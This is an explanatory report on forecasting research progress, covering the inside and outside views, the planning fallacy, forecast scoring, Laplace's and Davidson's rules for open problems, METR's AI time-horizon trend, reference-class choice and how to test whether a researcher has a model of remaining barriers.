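# Inside and outside views of research progress, and how to test a researcher's judgement of what stands in the way

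## What are the inside view and the outside view?

The inside view and the outside view are two ways of forecasting. Someone who takes the inside view works from the details of the case, such as what has to happen and what could stop it. Someone who takes the outside view sets most of those details aside and looks at how similar cases turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction in the 1970s while studying how experts estimate uncertain quantities. Planners now use it for building projects, and people also use it when they argue about how soon a scientific problem will be solved.

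The usual illustration is a story about a school curriculum project, which Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) date to 1976 in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces their account. Kahneman had put together a team to write a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write down how many months it would take to get a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall how other teams building a new curriculum had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that finished in less than seven years or took more than ten. He thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average compared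 with the others.

Nobody disputed the figures, and the team carried on as before. The book took about eight more years. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used it.

The expert had himself written down an estimate of about two years. He knew the history of the other teams but did not use it until someone asked. In *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, Kahneman (2007) said, "There was no contact between something he knew and something he said." The story is weak evidence, as Kahneman acknowledged. He admitted in the same talk that he had told it so often that he no longer knew whether he remembered the event or the story. In a later account, *Beware the 'inside view'*, he called the close match between the expert's forecast and the outcome "surely a fluke". He claimed only that a well-chosen set of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes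 shows that the inside estimate is nowhere near it.

### Intuitive prediction and the planning fallacy

The idea appears under other names in Kahneman and Tversky (1977), *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They distinguished singular information about the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel, from distributional information about the outcomes of similar cases, such as how novels generally sell. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scarce and unreliable, which results in an "internal approach" to prediction. An "external approach" treats the problem as one of many.

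The internal approach produces low estimates partly because people don't intuitively grasp how small risks combine. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds, and so on. Each failure is unlikely, but many are possible. If ten independent things must each go right, and each has a 95% chance, the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%. People may add some slack to the schedule, but they usually add too little because they stay anchored to their original estimate.

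Kahneman and Tversky called the resulting error the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, define it as a confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Someone without that knowledge is merely inexperienced. Wishful thinking explains some of the error, but Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often make this error even when they are penalized for underestimating.

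Buehler and colleagues tested this on 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5 days, excluding four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third of the students met their own best estimate. When they were asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could, their estimates averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half met their own worst-case estimate.

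Yet the students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Their estimates ranked the theses well, even though the predicted times were inaccurate. A researcher could similarly be right about which of two problems is harder but years out on when each will be solved. In a further study in the same paper, the optimism disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with the prediction. Being outside a project doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since observers in another study overestimated how long other people would take.

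Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a procedure for combining the two kinds of information, with a warning that nobody had evaluated it systematically. The forecaster chooses a set of similar cases, estimates their average and spread, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, and judges how well such intuitions usually predict outcomes. The last step pulls the estimate toward the average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

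Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, in practice between 0 (the intuitions are worthless) and 1 (they are perfect). In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, where books of its type average 4,000. He thinks he would rank two manuscripts correctly 80% of the time. A rough approximation of ρ is then 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If ρ were 0, he should predict 4,000 for every book of this type, however much he liked the manuscript. People have long disputed what value of ρ to use for a researcher's judgement.

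### Two forecasts of one open problem

Kahneman and Tversky saw research as a hard case for the external approach. One of their examples of a problem with little or no distributional information was predicting when someone would find an effective cure for leukemia. They wrote that the expert has only singular information to go on for such questions. But in the same report they suggest comparing a different quantity. The costs of developing two unlike technologies are hard to compare, but it is easier to compare the percentages by which the two projects overran their budgets. Similarly, nobody has a list of past cures for leukemia, but one can ask how long other problems of similar standing stayed open.

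Suppose two mathematicians, Ruth and Omar, must each give the chance that someone proves a certain conjecture within ten years. Ruth has worked on it. On her account a proof needs two things that nobody has: a sharper estimate for a certain kind of sum, and a way to carry the argument from a special case to the general one. Several groups have improved the estimate lately, so she expects that part to come. For the other part she has not heard one serious idea. She says 10%. Omar has never worked on the conjecture. He collects forty others of similar standing that had been open for about as long, finds that mathematicians proved twelve of them in the following ten years, and says 30%. (There are also formulas for cases where the record is much thinner than his.)

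Ruth's number is wrong if her list of obstacles is wrong. She may have missed one, or someone may find a proof that avoids the one she expects. Omar's number is wrong if his forty conjectures are a bad match, for instance because he took them from a history of mathematics, where solved conjectures are overrepresented. They should also react differently to new results. If a paper handles the general case, Ruth should change her number a lot, but Omar has little reason to change his unless he can find out which of his forty conjectures had a paper like that.

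A colleague of theirs says that the conjecture will surely be resolved within ten years, because mathematics always advances. She has neither Ruth's list nor Omar's count. She has a bare expectation of progress, which is a belief that a goal will be reached by some date, held without an account of what has to be solved. Omar has no such account either, but he has forty cases that someone else can check. In ordinary conversation, both would probably say that they were taking the outside view.

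### How "outside view" came to mean many things

Kokotajlo (2021), *Taboo "Outside View"*, discusses that looseness. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, listed from memory what people around him had meant by the term. The list began with counting how often something happened in similar cases, but it also included extending a trend, averaging several methods by feel, adjusting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or markets, distrusting claims that sound weird, and stating a "prior", a starting probability that might not be based on any data. His list for "inside view" was just as mixed, with detailed models of a mechanism alongside deference to a few trusted people and intuitions drawn from vivid imagining. Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI might arrive was on both lists.

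This is understandable, since none of the items on the first list requires a model of how the thing works, and each can be stretched to look like a count of past cases. A twenty-year trend can be read as a set of similar years, a survey of experts as one of many such surveys, some of which proved right, and an analogy as a comparison with a set of one or two cases. Kokotajlo granted that patterns like these exist, but thought he could shuffle the two lists together and find other patterns at least as principled.

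Studies had shown that people forecast better in some settings when they consult the record of similar cases. Kokotajlo's main worry was that the term "outside view" gave the same credibility to hunches that no study had tested. He roughly guessed that only about 20% of uses still involved a set of comparable cases. Even some of those were really analogies. He added a correction from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that a proper reference class needs a larger sample and closer similarity than an analogy does. He proposed permanently dropping the terms "inside view" and "outside view" and naming the method instead, as in "I'm extending this trend" or "I'm deferring to the market".

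A reviewer on LessWrong thought this went much too far, arguing that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet those words still refer to something real. The reviewer recalled the slogan mostly making conversations worse, and proposed a milder rule that people consider saying the more specific thing and ask others what they mean. Kokotajlo called the milder rule very sensible but stood by his own. He thought they disagreed about how such conversations go in practice, which neither of them had measured. Another reader kept the two terms because they mark a difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, without implying that either is better. The reference entry *Inside vs. outside view* on the EA Forum, a site of the effective altruism movement, lists two more uses. One contrasts a view reached alone with a view that takes other people's opinions into account,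 and the other contrasts a first-person with a third-person perspective.

Kokotajlo seems right about the evidence, whether or not one accepts the ban. Late theses and abandoned curricula give some reason to consult past cases, but no reason to trust a survey of experts, which needs separate support. The rest of this report therefore uses both terms narrowly. An outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, without a model of the current case. The similar cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them, which is twelve in forty for Omar. An inside view, such as Ruth's, is a forecast based on the details of the current case. The report refers to trend extrapolation, analogy and deference by name instead of calling them outside views.

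### How to score a forecast

Ruth said 10% and Omar said 30%. A proof of the conjecture would favour Omar a little, but it would not show that he is the better forecaster, since both of them allowed for it. A fair comparison needs many questions, each with a resolution, which is a way of settling the question by a rule fixed in advance. "Someone proves it by 2035" is a poor rule because it leaves open whether a preprint counts, and whether a proof counts if it has a gap that the author repairs a year later. "Yes, if one of these five journals accepts a complete proof by 31 December 2035" leaves much less to argue about. A person's track record is all of their resolved forecasts, including the misses, scored by one rule.

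The simplest thing to check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky described the same test for ranges. If people give ranges that they are 98% sure contain the true value, that value should fall outside the range about 2% of the time. In the studies they cited, it typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature did far better, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to repetition and prompt feedback. Mathematicians who forecast proofs get little repetition or prompt feedback.

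Calibration alone is cheap, though. If 30% of the conjectures in a class fall within ten years, anyone can be well calibrated by saying 30% to each of them, without any idea which ones will go. Two other scores also reward telling the cases apart. Write p for the probability given to an event, and o for the outcome, 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the mean squared gap over N forecasts:

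Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Written as a penalty, it is the mean of −ln(that probability). Lower is better for both this score and the Brier score. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.693 on the logarithmic score.

Forecasters can't improve their expected result on either score by misstating their beliefs. Suppose Ruth believes an event has probability q but states p. Her expected Brier penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p equals q, so she minimizes her expected penalty by stating q. The same holds for the logarithmic score.

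Take three more conjectures, A, B and C. Omar gives each of them his base rate, and Ruth judges them one by one. By the deadline someone has proved A, while B and C are still open.

| Conjecture | Outcome | Ruth's p | Squared gap | Log penalty | Omar's p | Squared gap | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | proved | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 1.204 |
| B | open | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.916 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.357 |
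| C | open | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.357 |
| Mean | | | 0.127 | 0.376 | | 0.223 | 0.639 |

Omar is about as well calibrated as three cases allow, since he gave each conjecture 30% and one of the three was proved. Ruth still beats him on both scores because she gave a high probability to the one that was proved. But if she had given B 99% instead of 60%, her Brier score would be 0.333 and her logarithmic penalty 1.605, both much worse than Omar's. The logarithmic penalty is especially large for confident misses, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. If A had also stayed open, Ruth's original forecasts would have scored 0.393 on the Brier rule against Omar's 0.09. Since a single proof can reverse the ranking, three forecasts are very little evidence of which forecaster to trust.

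## How can research progress be forecast without knowing what remains to be solved?

Omar had forty comparable conjectures to count, but forecasters often know only when people began working on a problem and that nobody has solved it. Two simple formulas turn those facts into a probability that it will be solved. If someone has also measured progress over the years, the forecaster can extend the trend. None of these methods needs a list like Ruth's of what is still missing.

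Take a problem that has been open for 40 years. What is the chance that someone solves it in the next 10?

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it rose on each of the last N days. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without. After three sunrises this gives 80%, while the fraction of past successes alone gives 100%, which is far too confident.

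For an unsolved problem, each year is a trial, and so far every trial has failed. After n failures the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2). To forecast m years ahead, multiply the chances of failing in each year:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. With n = 40 and m = 10, the chance of ten more failures is 41/51, or about 80%, so the chance of a solution is about 20%.

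That looks reasonable, but the rule gives strange answers for a new problem. With n = 0, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) applies this to the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which most people treat as the start of AI research. By Laplace's rule, the people there should have given even odds that within a year someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human.

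The early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial, which is an arbitrary choice. For the same problem, the chance of success in the first ten years is 99% if a trial lasts a month, 91% if it lasts a year, and 83% if it lasts two years.

### A lower chance for the first year

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept Laplace's trials but dropped his starting assumption. Tom Davidson wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy to estimate when someone might build AGI. He let the forecaster choose p, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next m years is

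1 − (n + 1/p − 1)/(n + m + 1/p − 1)

With p = 1/2 this is Laplace's rule again. With p = 1/100, the answer for our problem is 1 − 139/149, or about 7%.

The formula is easier to read if we write b for 1/p − 1. It then simplifies to m/(n + m + b), where b is the number of years in which the forecaster originally gave the problem a 50% chance of being solved. Laplace's rule amounts to expecting an even chance within one year. Here are the forecasts for the 40-year-old problem with other choices:

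| First-year chance (p) | Years to an even chance, judged at the start (b) | Chance of a solution in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 19.6% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 10.1% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 6.7% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 2.9% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.0% |

Every row has the same 40 years of failure, so the forecasts differ only because of what the forecaster believed before anyone started. If she expected a quick solution, 40 failed years lower her estimate a lot. If she started at 1/100, they only lower the chance for the next year from 1/100 to 1/140. Davidson likewise concluded that decades of failure are a good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive soon, but can't justify a very low forecast on their own. Someone who gives a very low number must have expected the work to take hundreds or thousands of years.

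The table also shows why it makes sense to choose the time to an even chance first and then work out p for whatever unit of trial is convenient. Suppose the forecaster switches from years to months but leaves p at 1/100. The problem now has an even chance of being solved within 99 months instead of 99 years, and her ten-year forecast rises from 6.7% to 17%. If she instead converts the 99 years to 1,188 months and works out p from that, her forecast stays at 6.7%.

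People often use a shortcut derived from Laplace's rule, which is to assume that something that has gone on for 40 years will probably go on for about another 40. Davidson's counterexample is a building that has stood for a month. We should expect it to last much more than another month, because most buildings do. The shortcut works only when something has already lasted far longer than anyone expected at the start.

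Davidson's full rule has another setting, v, which he called the number of virtual successes. The chance of success in the next trial is 1/(1/p + n/v), and the calculations above all use v = 1. A larger v means the forecaster is more confident in her original p and so lowers it less after each failure. Starting at 1/100, a century of failure lowers the yearly chance to 1/110 if v is 10, to 1/200 if v is 1, and to 1/1100 if v is 0.1. Davidson thought the first change was too small and the last too large, and he preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

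He also allowed for the possibility that the goal is impossible. Suppose the forecaster with p = 1/100 had initially given that a 20% chance. After 40 years of failure, she should raise it to about 26%. Her forecast of success in the next ten years would then be 5.0%, compared with 6.7% if she had assumed the goal was possible.

### A constant chance each year

If v is extremely large, the forecaster learns nothing from failure and gives the same chance every year. In continuous time, the chance of a solution within t years is then

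1 − exp(−λt)

where λ is the yearly rate of solution, or hazard rate. The time in which half of all such problems fall, the half-life, is ln 2/λ. A problem's age doesn't matter in this model. One that has been open for 4 years and one that has been open for 400 have the same chance of falling in the next ten.

This degree of confidence requires many past cases. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes an attempt by the research group AI Impacts to collect them. In 2014 the group took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved. It updated the list in 2020, then estimated the fraction still open after any given number of years with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times. The method also uses the unsolved conjectures, since a problem that has been open for 80 years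 is evidence about how often problems are solved in their first 80 years, even though nobody knows when it will be solved.

An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the results closely. This means that any conjecture on the list that is still open has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year, or 5.8% over ten years. Davidson's formula with p = 1/100 gives a similar figure of 6.7%, although the two calculations have little in common.

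The good fit is a bit odd, though, because some conjectures are presumably much easier than others. Mathematicians should solve the easy ones early, so the yearly chance of a solution ought to fall as the surviving problems get older. Davidson's formula includes this fall, while the exponential assumes a constant chance. Perhaps the number of mathematicians grew over the same centuries and roughly cancelled out the effect. If so, the constant rate is a coincidence, and there is little reason to expect it to continue if the growth changes.

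Bergal also lists several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short, or if it was hard, which would make the estimate too long. The data included few conjectures at the longest durations, and famous conjectures may be a poor guide to ordinary ones. Omar's twelve in forty corresponds to a half-life of about 19 years. He would give 30% for a conjecture where a colleague using the Wikipedia list would give 6%, even though both had counted honestly.

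### When more people start working on the problem

The calendar version treats a year in which two people work on a problem the same as a year in which two hundred do. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years the field has ever accumulated. Going from 100 to 101 researcher-years then counts as much as going from 1,000 to 1,010, so extra work has diminishing returns. If the total grows by the same percentage every year, every year has the same number of trials, and the model behaves like the calendar version.

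The difference appears when a field grows unusually fast. Davidson took 4.3% a year as normal growth, the average for US research between 1930 and 2014. For AI he used about 11%, based on the growth in published papers, so one year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half normal years. This raised his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. When he instead counted increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system, the estimate rose to 15%.

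For the 40-year-old problem with p = 1/100, the ten-year forecast rises from 7% to 11% if effort has always grown at the faster rate and continues to do so. It rises to 15% if effort grew at the normal rate for 40 years and only now speeds up. The second forecast is higher because there have been fewer failed trials so far, but there will be just as many new ones in the next decade. A recent surge of interest is therefore a better reason to raise a forecast than a long history of growth.

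Mathematics has had such a surge. Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that activity on the site grew and that many people joined in the autumn of 2025. Many of the newcomers used large language models. The fourth most prolific commenter, Wouter van Doorn, worked for a customer service company and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics ten years earlier. The rate at which problems were solved when a few specialists looked at them now and then would be a poor guide to the rate after the surge.

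It could also mislead if some of the problems had already been solved. Scientific American reported that the models helped mostly by doing a kind of literature search, though they often combined known theorems into new or improved solutions and in at least two cases produced an original proof with little human input. When a search finds an existing solution, the problem was never really open, and the records overstated how long it had gone unsolved. Any count of "open" problems includes some errors like this, and a better search engine can remove them all at once, so what looks like a burst of new mathematics is partly a correction to the data.

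Defenders of simple models can reply that forecasters can count effort instead of years. That works if the forecaster knows how much effort people will make and how the returns diminish. Davidson's 1% rule is one guess about those returns. He rejected the simpler rule that each researcher-year has the same chance of success because, when effort is growing, that rule is as optimistic after a thousand years of failure as after fifty.

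### Extending a measured trend

The formulas above use only the fact that a problem is unsolved. Sometimes there is also a number that has been changing for years, such as the cost of a battery. Engineers often forecast costs with an experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles:

cost = a × (total production)^(−k)

Here a and k are constants that the forecaster fits to past data. Theodore Wright described the pattern for aircraft in 1936. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings bring it to 0.8³, or about half. The curve doesn't give a date, because that depends on how fast total production grows. Three doublings take about 8 years at 30% growth a year, and about 22 years at 10%. The forecaster therefore has to predict how much people will make, which may or may not be easier than predicting the technology's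 progress directly.

Other trends track progress against time. Under Moore's law, the density of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, the law held for more than 50 years. Intel cofounder Gordon Moore first predicted a doubling every year, then lengthened the interval to two years in 1975. When production grows at a steady rate, a trend over time and an experience curve fit the data equally well. Their forecasts differ only when the growth rate changes.

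### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tested AI models on the same tasks. Models succeed more often on tasks that take people less time. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve of success rate against human time and used it to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, which they called the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires more reliable success.

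Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. When the researchers plotted the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against release date, the points lay near a straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. They noted that the growth might have sped up in 2024.

By January 2026 there were more models and a larger set of tasks, and METR (2026) published doubling times for several periods. The last column shows what each doubling time would mean if it held for two years.

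| Models included | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 13 times |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 48 times |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | about 290 times |

A one-hour horizon would grow to 13 hours on the first line and about 290 hours on the last, though all three lines come from the same measurements. A short window is better if the pace really changed, but it leaves fewer models to fit, so chance affects the fit more. The estimate also depends on the tasks. With METR's earlier set, the doubling time from 2023 onwards was 165 days, with an uncertainty interval of 129 to 211 days.

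Individual estimates can also be very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, twice the figure for the previous leader two months earlier. The interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact.

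METR's method is robust to errors in level. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the true curve would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, which is just under two years at seven months per doubling. An error in the doubling time is more serious because its effect grows with each year of the forecast. The doubling time is also what people disagree about.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR had spent over two months examining the company's internal data. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times. An earlier Anthropic document had given 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to the unreleased models it had added. METR also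 warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He wrote that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short time to measure a growth rate. But his claim and METR's can both be true, since METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate real improvement. Extending the line therefore forecasts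 progress only on such tasks, and a forecaster needs a separate argument to say anything about the untidy work of a research project.

Besides extending the trend, METR took an inside view by looking for things that might stop it, such as limits on algorithms, computing power or data. Infobae reports that METR found no major obstacle for the next 12 months, but was not confident in this because it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the review.

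### Which cases should count?

Every problem belongs to many classes. A conjecture in number theory might also belong to the classes of famous conjectures, conjectures from the 1980s, and conjectures that three good mathematicians have given up on. The solution rate may be different in each class, and the formulas don't determine which class's rate to use, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem.

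Davidson ran into this problem when he had to choose p for AGI. One of his classes was ambitious but feasible technologies that a scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successful examples, which took a median of 75 years, but the list left out projects that failed. Depending on how much he allowed for those failures, this class alone gave values of p from a lower bound of 1/3000 to an optimistic 1/50, which correspond to chances of AGI by 2036 of about 0.5% and 12%. For mathematical conjectures he used 1/170, from the AI Impacts data. This was the best data he had, but he thought the class was his least informative because proving a conjecture isn't much like building AGI.

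Davidson used several weak reference classes, weighted them by relevance and published a range. With the different kinds of trial included, the range ran from 1% to 18%, with a central estimate of 8%. He called the choices highly subjective. The method can still be useful, because critics can see which inputs drive the result and substitute their own. A test on past cases would make it more convincing. Davidson suggested checking how the method would have done on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter, but he left this for future work.

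People can choose the reference class after they have chosen the answer. Someone who wants a high number can name five of Omar's forty conjectures that were solved and say that problems like this one always get solved. Laplace's rule turns five successes in five trials into a 6/7 chance, or 86%. Someone else can name five that stayed open and get 14%. Both sets of examples are true, but anyone could have found five such examples whatever the real rate was, so they are almost no evidence about it.

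A straight line through twenty yearly measurements is much harder to rig than a set of five chosen analogies, because the forecaster has to include every year and measure each in the same way. The scatter around the line gives an idea of how far off the next point might be. She can also fit the line to the first fifteen years and see how well it predicts the last five, a check that the analogies don't allow. The measurements aren't independent, since each year starts from where the last one ended, and she still has to choose when the series begins. But other people can test how much that choice matters by trying a different starting year, as they can with METR's doubling times.

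Even a trend line that fits well rests on the judgement that next year will resemble the previous twenty. Many problems have no twenty-year record of measurements, so forecasters may have only analogies with past cases. It then helps to set the rule for including cases before looking up how they ended, and to list the ones left out.

### Several missing pieces

Research usually goes in stages, but the formulas for unsolved problems don't reflect this. The chance of success should be close to zero in the first few years, while people are still building what they need, and then rise. Davidson tested whether this mattered by modelling AGI as several independent tasks that must all succeed, and as a sequence of steps. He kept the chance of success over the first century the same as in the simple model. After about 50 years, the yearly chances in these models were within a factor of two of those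 in the simple model.

The reason is that the forecaster in these models doesn't know how many steps are left. After several decades, she has to allow for the possibility that there is only one. Davidson deliberately left out knowledge of the state of AI research, because he wanted a starting point that people could then adjust (a later section explains how). Adding even a small piece of such knowledge, the assumption that there would be no AGI by 2025, lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

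Knowing how many parts remain makes a much larger difference. Under Laplace's rule, after failure from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success by 2036 is 20% if one part is missing. If the missing parts are independent and people have been trying to solve all of them since 1956, the chance is 4% with two parts and 0.8% with three. Real parts are rarely independent, because a technique that solves one often helps with another, and this raises the forecast. The forecast would also be higher if people started on some parts only recently. But to make any of these adjustments, the forecaster has to know what the missing parts are, as Ruth claimed to.

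## What does it take to have a model of the open questions?

Ruth gave her conjecture a 10% chance because she thought a proof needed two things that nobody had. Each is a barrier, an unsolved problem that someone thinks people must solve or avoid to reach a stated goal. A list of barriers is the start of a model of the open questions. To complete the model, Ruth must explain why each barrier blocks a proof, whether progress on one would help with the other, and what she would expect to see if someone solved or avoided one of them.

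Her colleague who thinks that mathematics always advances has none of this. The colleague may still be right about the date when Ruth is wrong. But of the two, only Ruth can tell which of next year's papers bear on the conjecture.

Many people fall somewhere in between. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 and asked them to answer from their own picture of the world instead of deferring to others. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly an existing kind of large language model with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Some named what might be missing. Adam Gleave thought that developers could run out of training data and would then need a system that learned more efficiently. Ryan Greenblatt thought that models might have to reason in something other than words. McLean also asked some interviewees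 how many more breakthroughs the field needed on the scale of the transformer, the design behind current language models. An answer such as "two" is more specific than a bare expectation of progress, but it provides no way to tell when one of the two has happened.

### Arguing from unpredictability

People who disagree about how soon a problem will be solved often agree that research is hard to predict. Yudkowsky (2017) collected examples in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky's explanation was that when you can't see how to do something, it feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty.

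He meant this as a warning that AGI might come sooner than researchers thought. Others see the same examples as grounds for hope about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Some researchers have worked on alignment for years and despair of solving it. The optimists reply that despair is normal at the edge of a field, that a solution could still come next year, and that few people have tried.

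Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, objected to a similar step in forecasts of AGI. Bouchard argued that AI models could not learn from video in anything like the way language models learn from text. Bouchard accepted that someone would eventually solve this, but "everything will be solved eventually, barring catastrophe". A forecaster who assumes away one sub-problem might as well assume away the whole problem and pick any year.

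Bouchard's argument is stronger, because unpredictability by itself doesn't favour an early date over a late one. The stories about Wright and Fermi are also selected. People remember them because success came so soon, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that other people had said "fifty years" when it was true. A commenter on his essay gave the example of rolling a 20-sided die until you get a 1. Before every roll, including the one that succeeds, you should expect to need 20 more, so your last forecast is far too high even though your reasoning was sound. This is the constant yearly chance from the previous section. The two stories do count against being nearly certain that success won't come soon just because you can't see how to achieve it.

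Yudkowsky's further objection also applies to Ruth. He argued that to know AGI is decades away, we would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard they are to get, and that we are unlikely to know this until we have them all. The people with the best ideas also determine how fast the field moves, so a list written by someone with average knowledge of it will include problems that the leading group has already partly solved. If he is right, nobody has a complete model of the open questions for a goal like AGI. An incomplete model can still support a conditional forecast, such as "not before someone finds a way to do X", even if it isn't enough to predict when that will happen.

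He also gave little weight to the argument that AGI must be far off because current systems take so much work. He estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier. So the difficulty of a problem with current tools is a weak reason to call it a barrier, unless there is also an explanation of why better tools of the same kind wouldn't help.

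### How to tell whether someone has a model

At a conference where most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two people made tentative suggestions. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that the reader can only interpret by understanding the situation. The best recent result had been between 50% and 60%. A few months later someone reached about 70%, so the prediction still stood when Yudkowsky wrote about it, but with a year left to go.

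The words "least impressive" make this question difficult. Anyone who is sure that AGI is more than ten years away can safely answer "AGI", since that also rules it out within two years. It is harder to name the easiest feat that they would still rule out. The easier that feat is, the more their model excludes, and the short deadline lets other people check the answer.

Yudkowsky concluded from the silence that most confident talk about AGI being far away (or near) came from "no models" at all. He half accepted a kinder explanation, that the panel knew how fast the field moved and became cautious when asked for specifics. But then they should have been just as cautious about AGI. A conference hall is also a poor place to think, and a written question with a week to answer it would test knowledge more than nerve. The question is less useful in a slow field like number theory, where Ruth and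 anyone else in her department can name a hundred results that nobody will prove in two years.

For a slow field, it is better to ask how the forecast would change if someone solved one of the open questions tomorrow. Suppose Ruth gives the sharper estimate a 90% chance within ten years and the step to the general case 11%, so her forecast for both is about 10%. A paper that supplies the estimate would raise her forecast only to 11%, while one that handles the general case would raise it to 90%. Someone whose forecast rises by the same few points after any good news is reacting to the general mood of the field, even if she can list many open questions.

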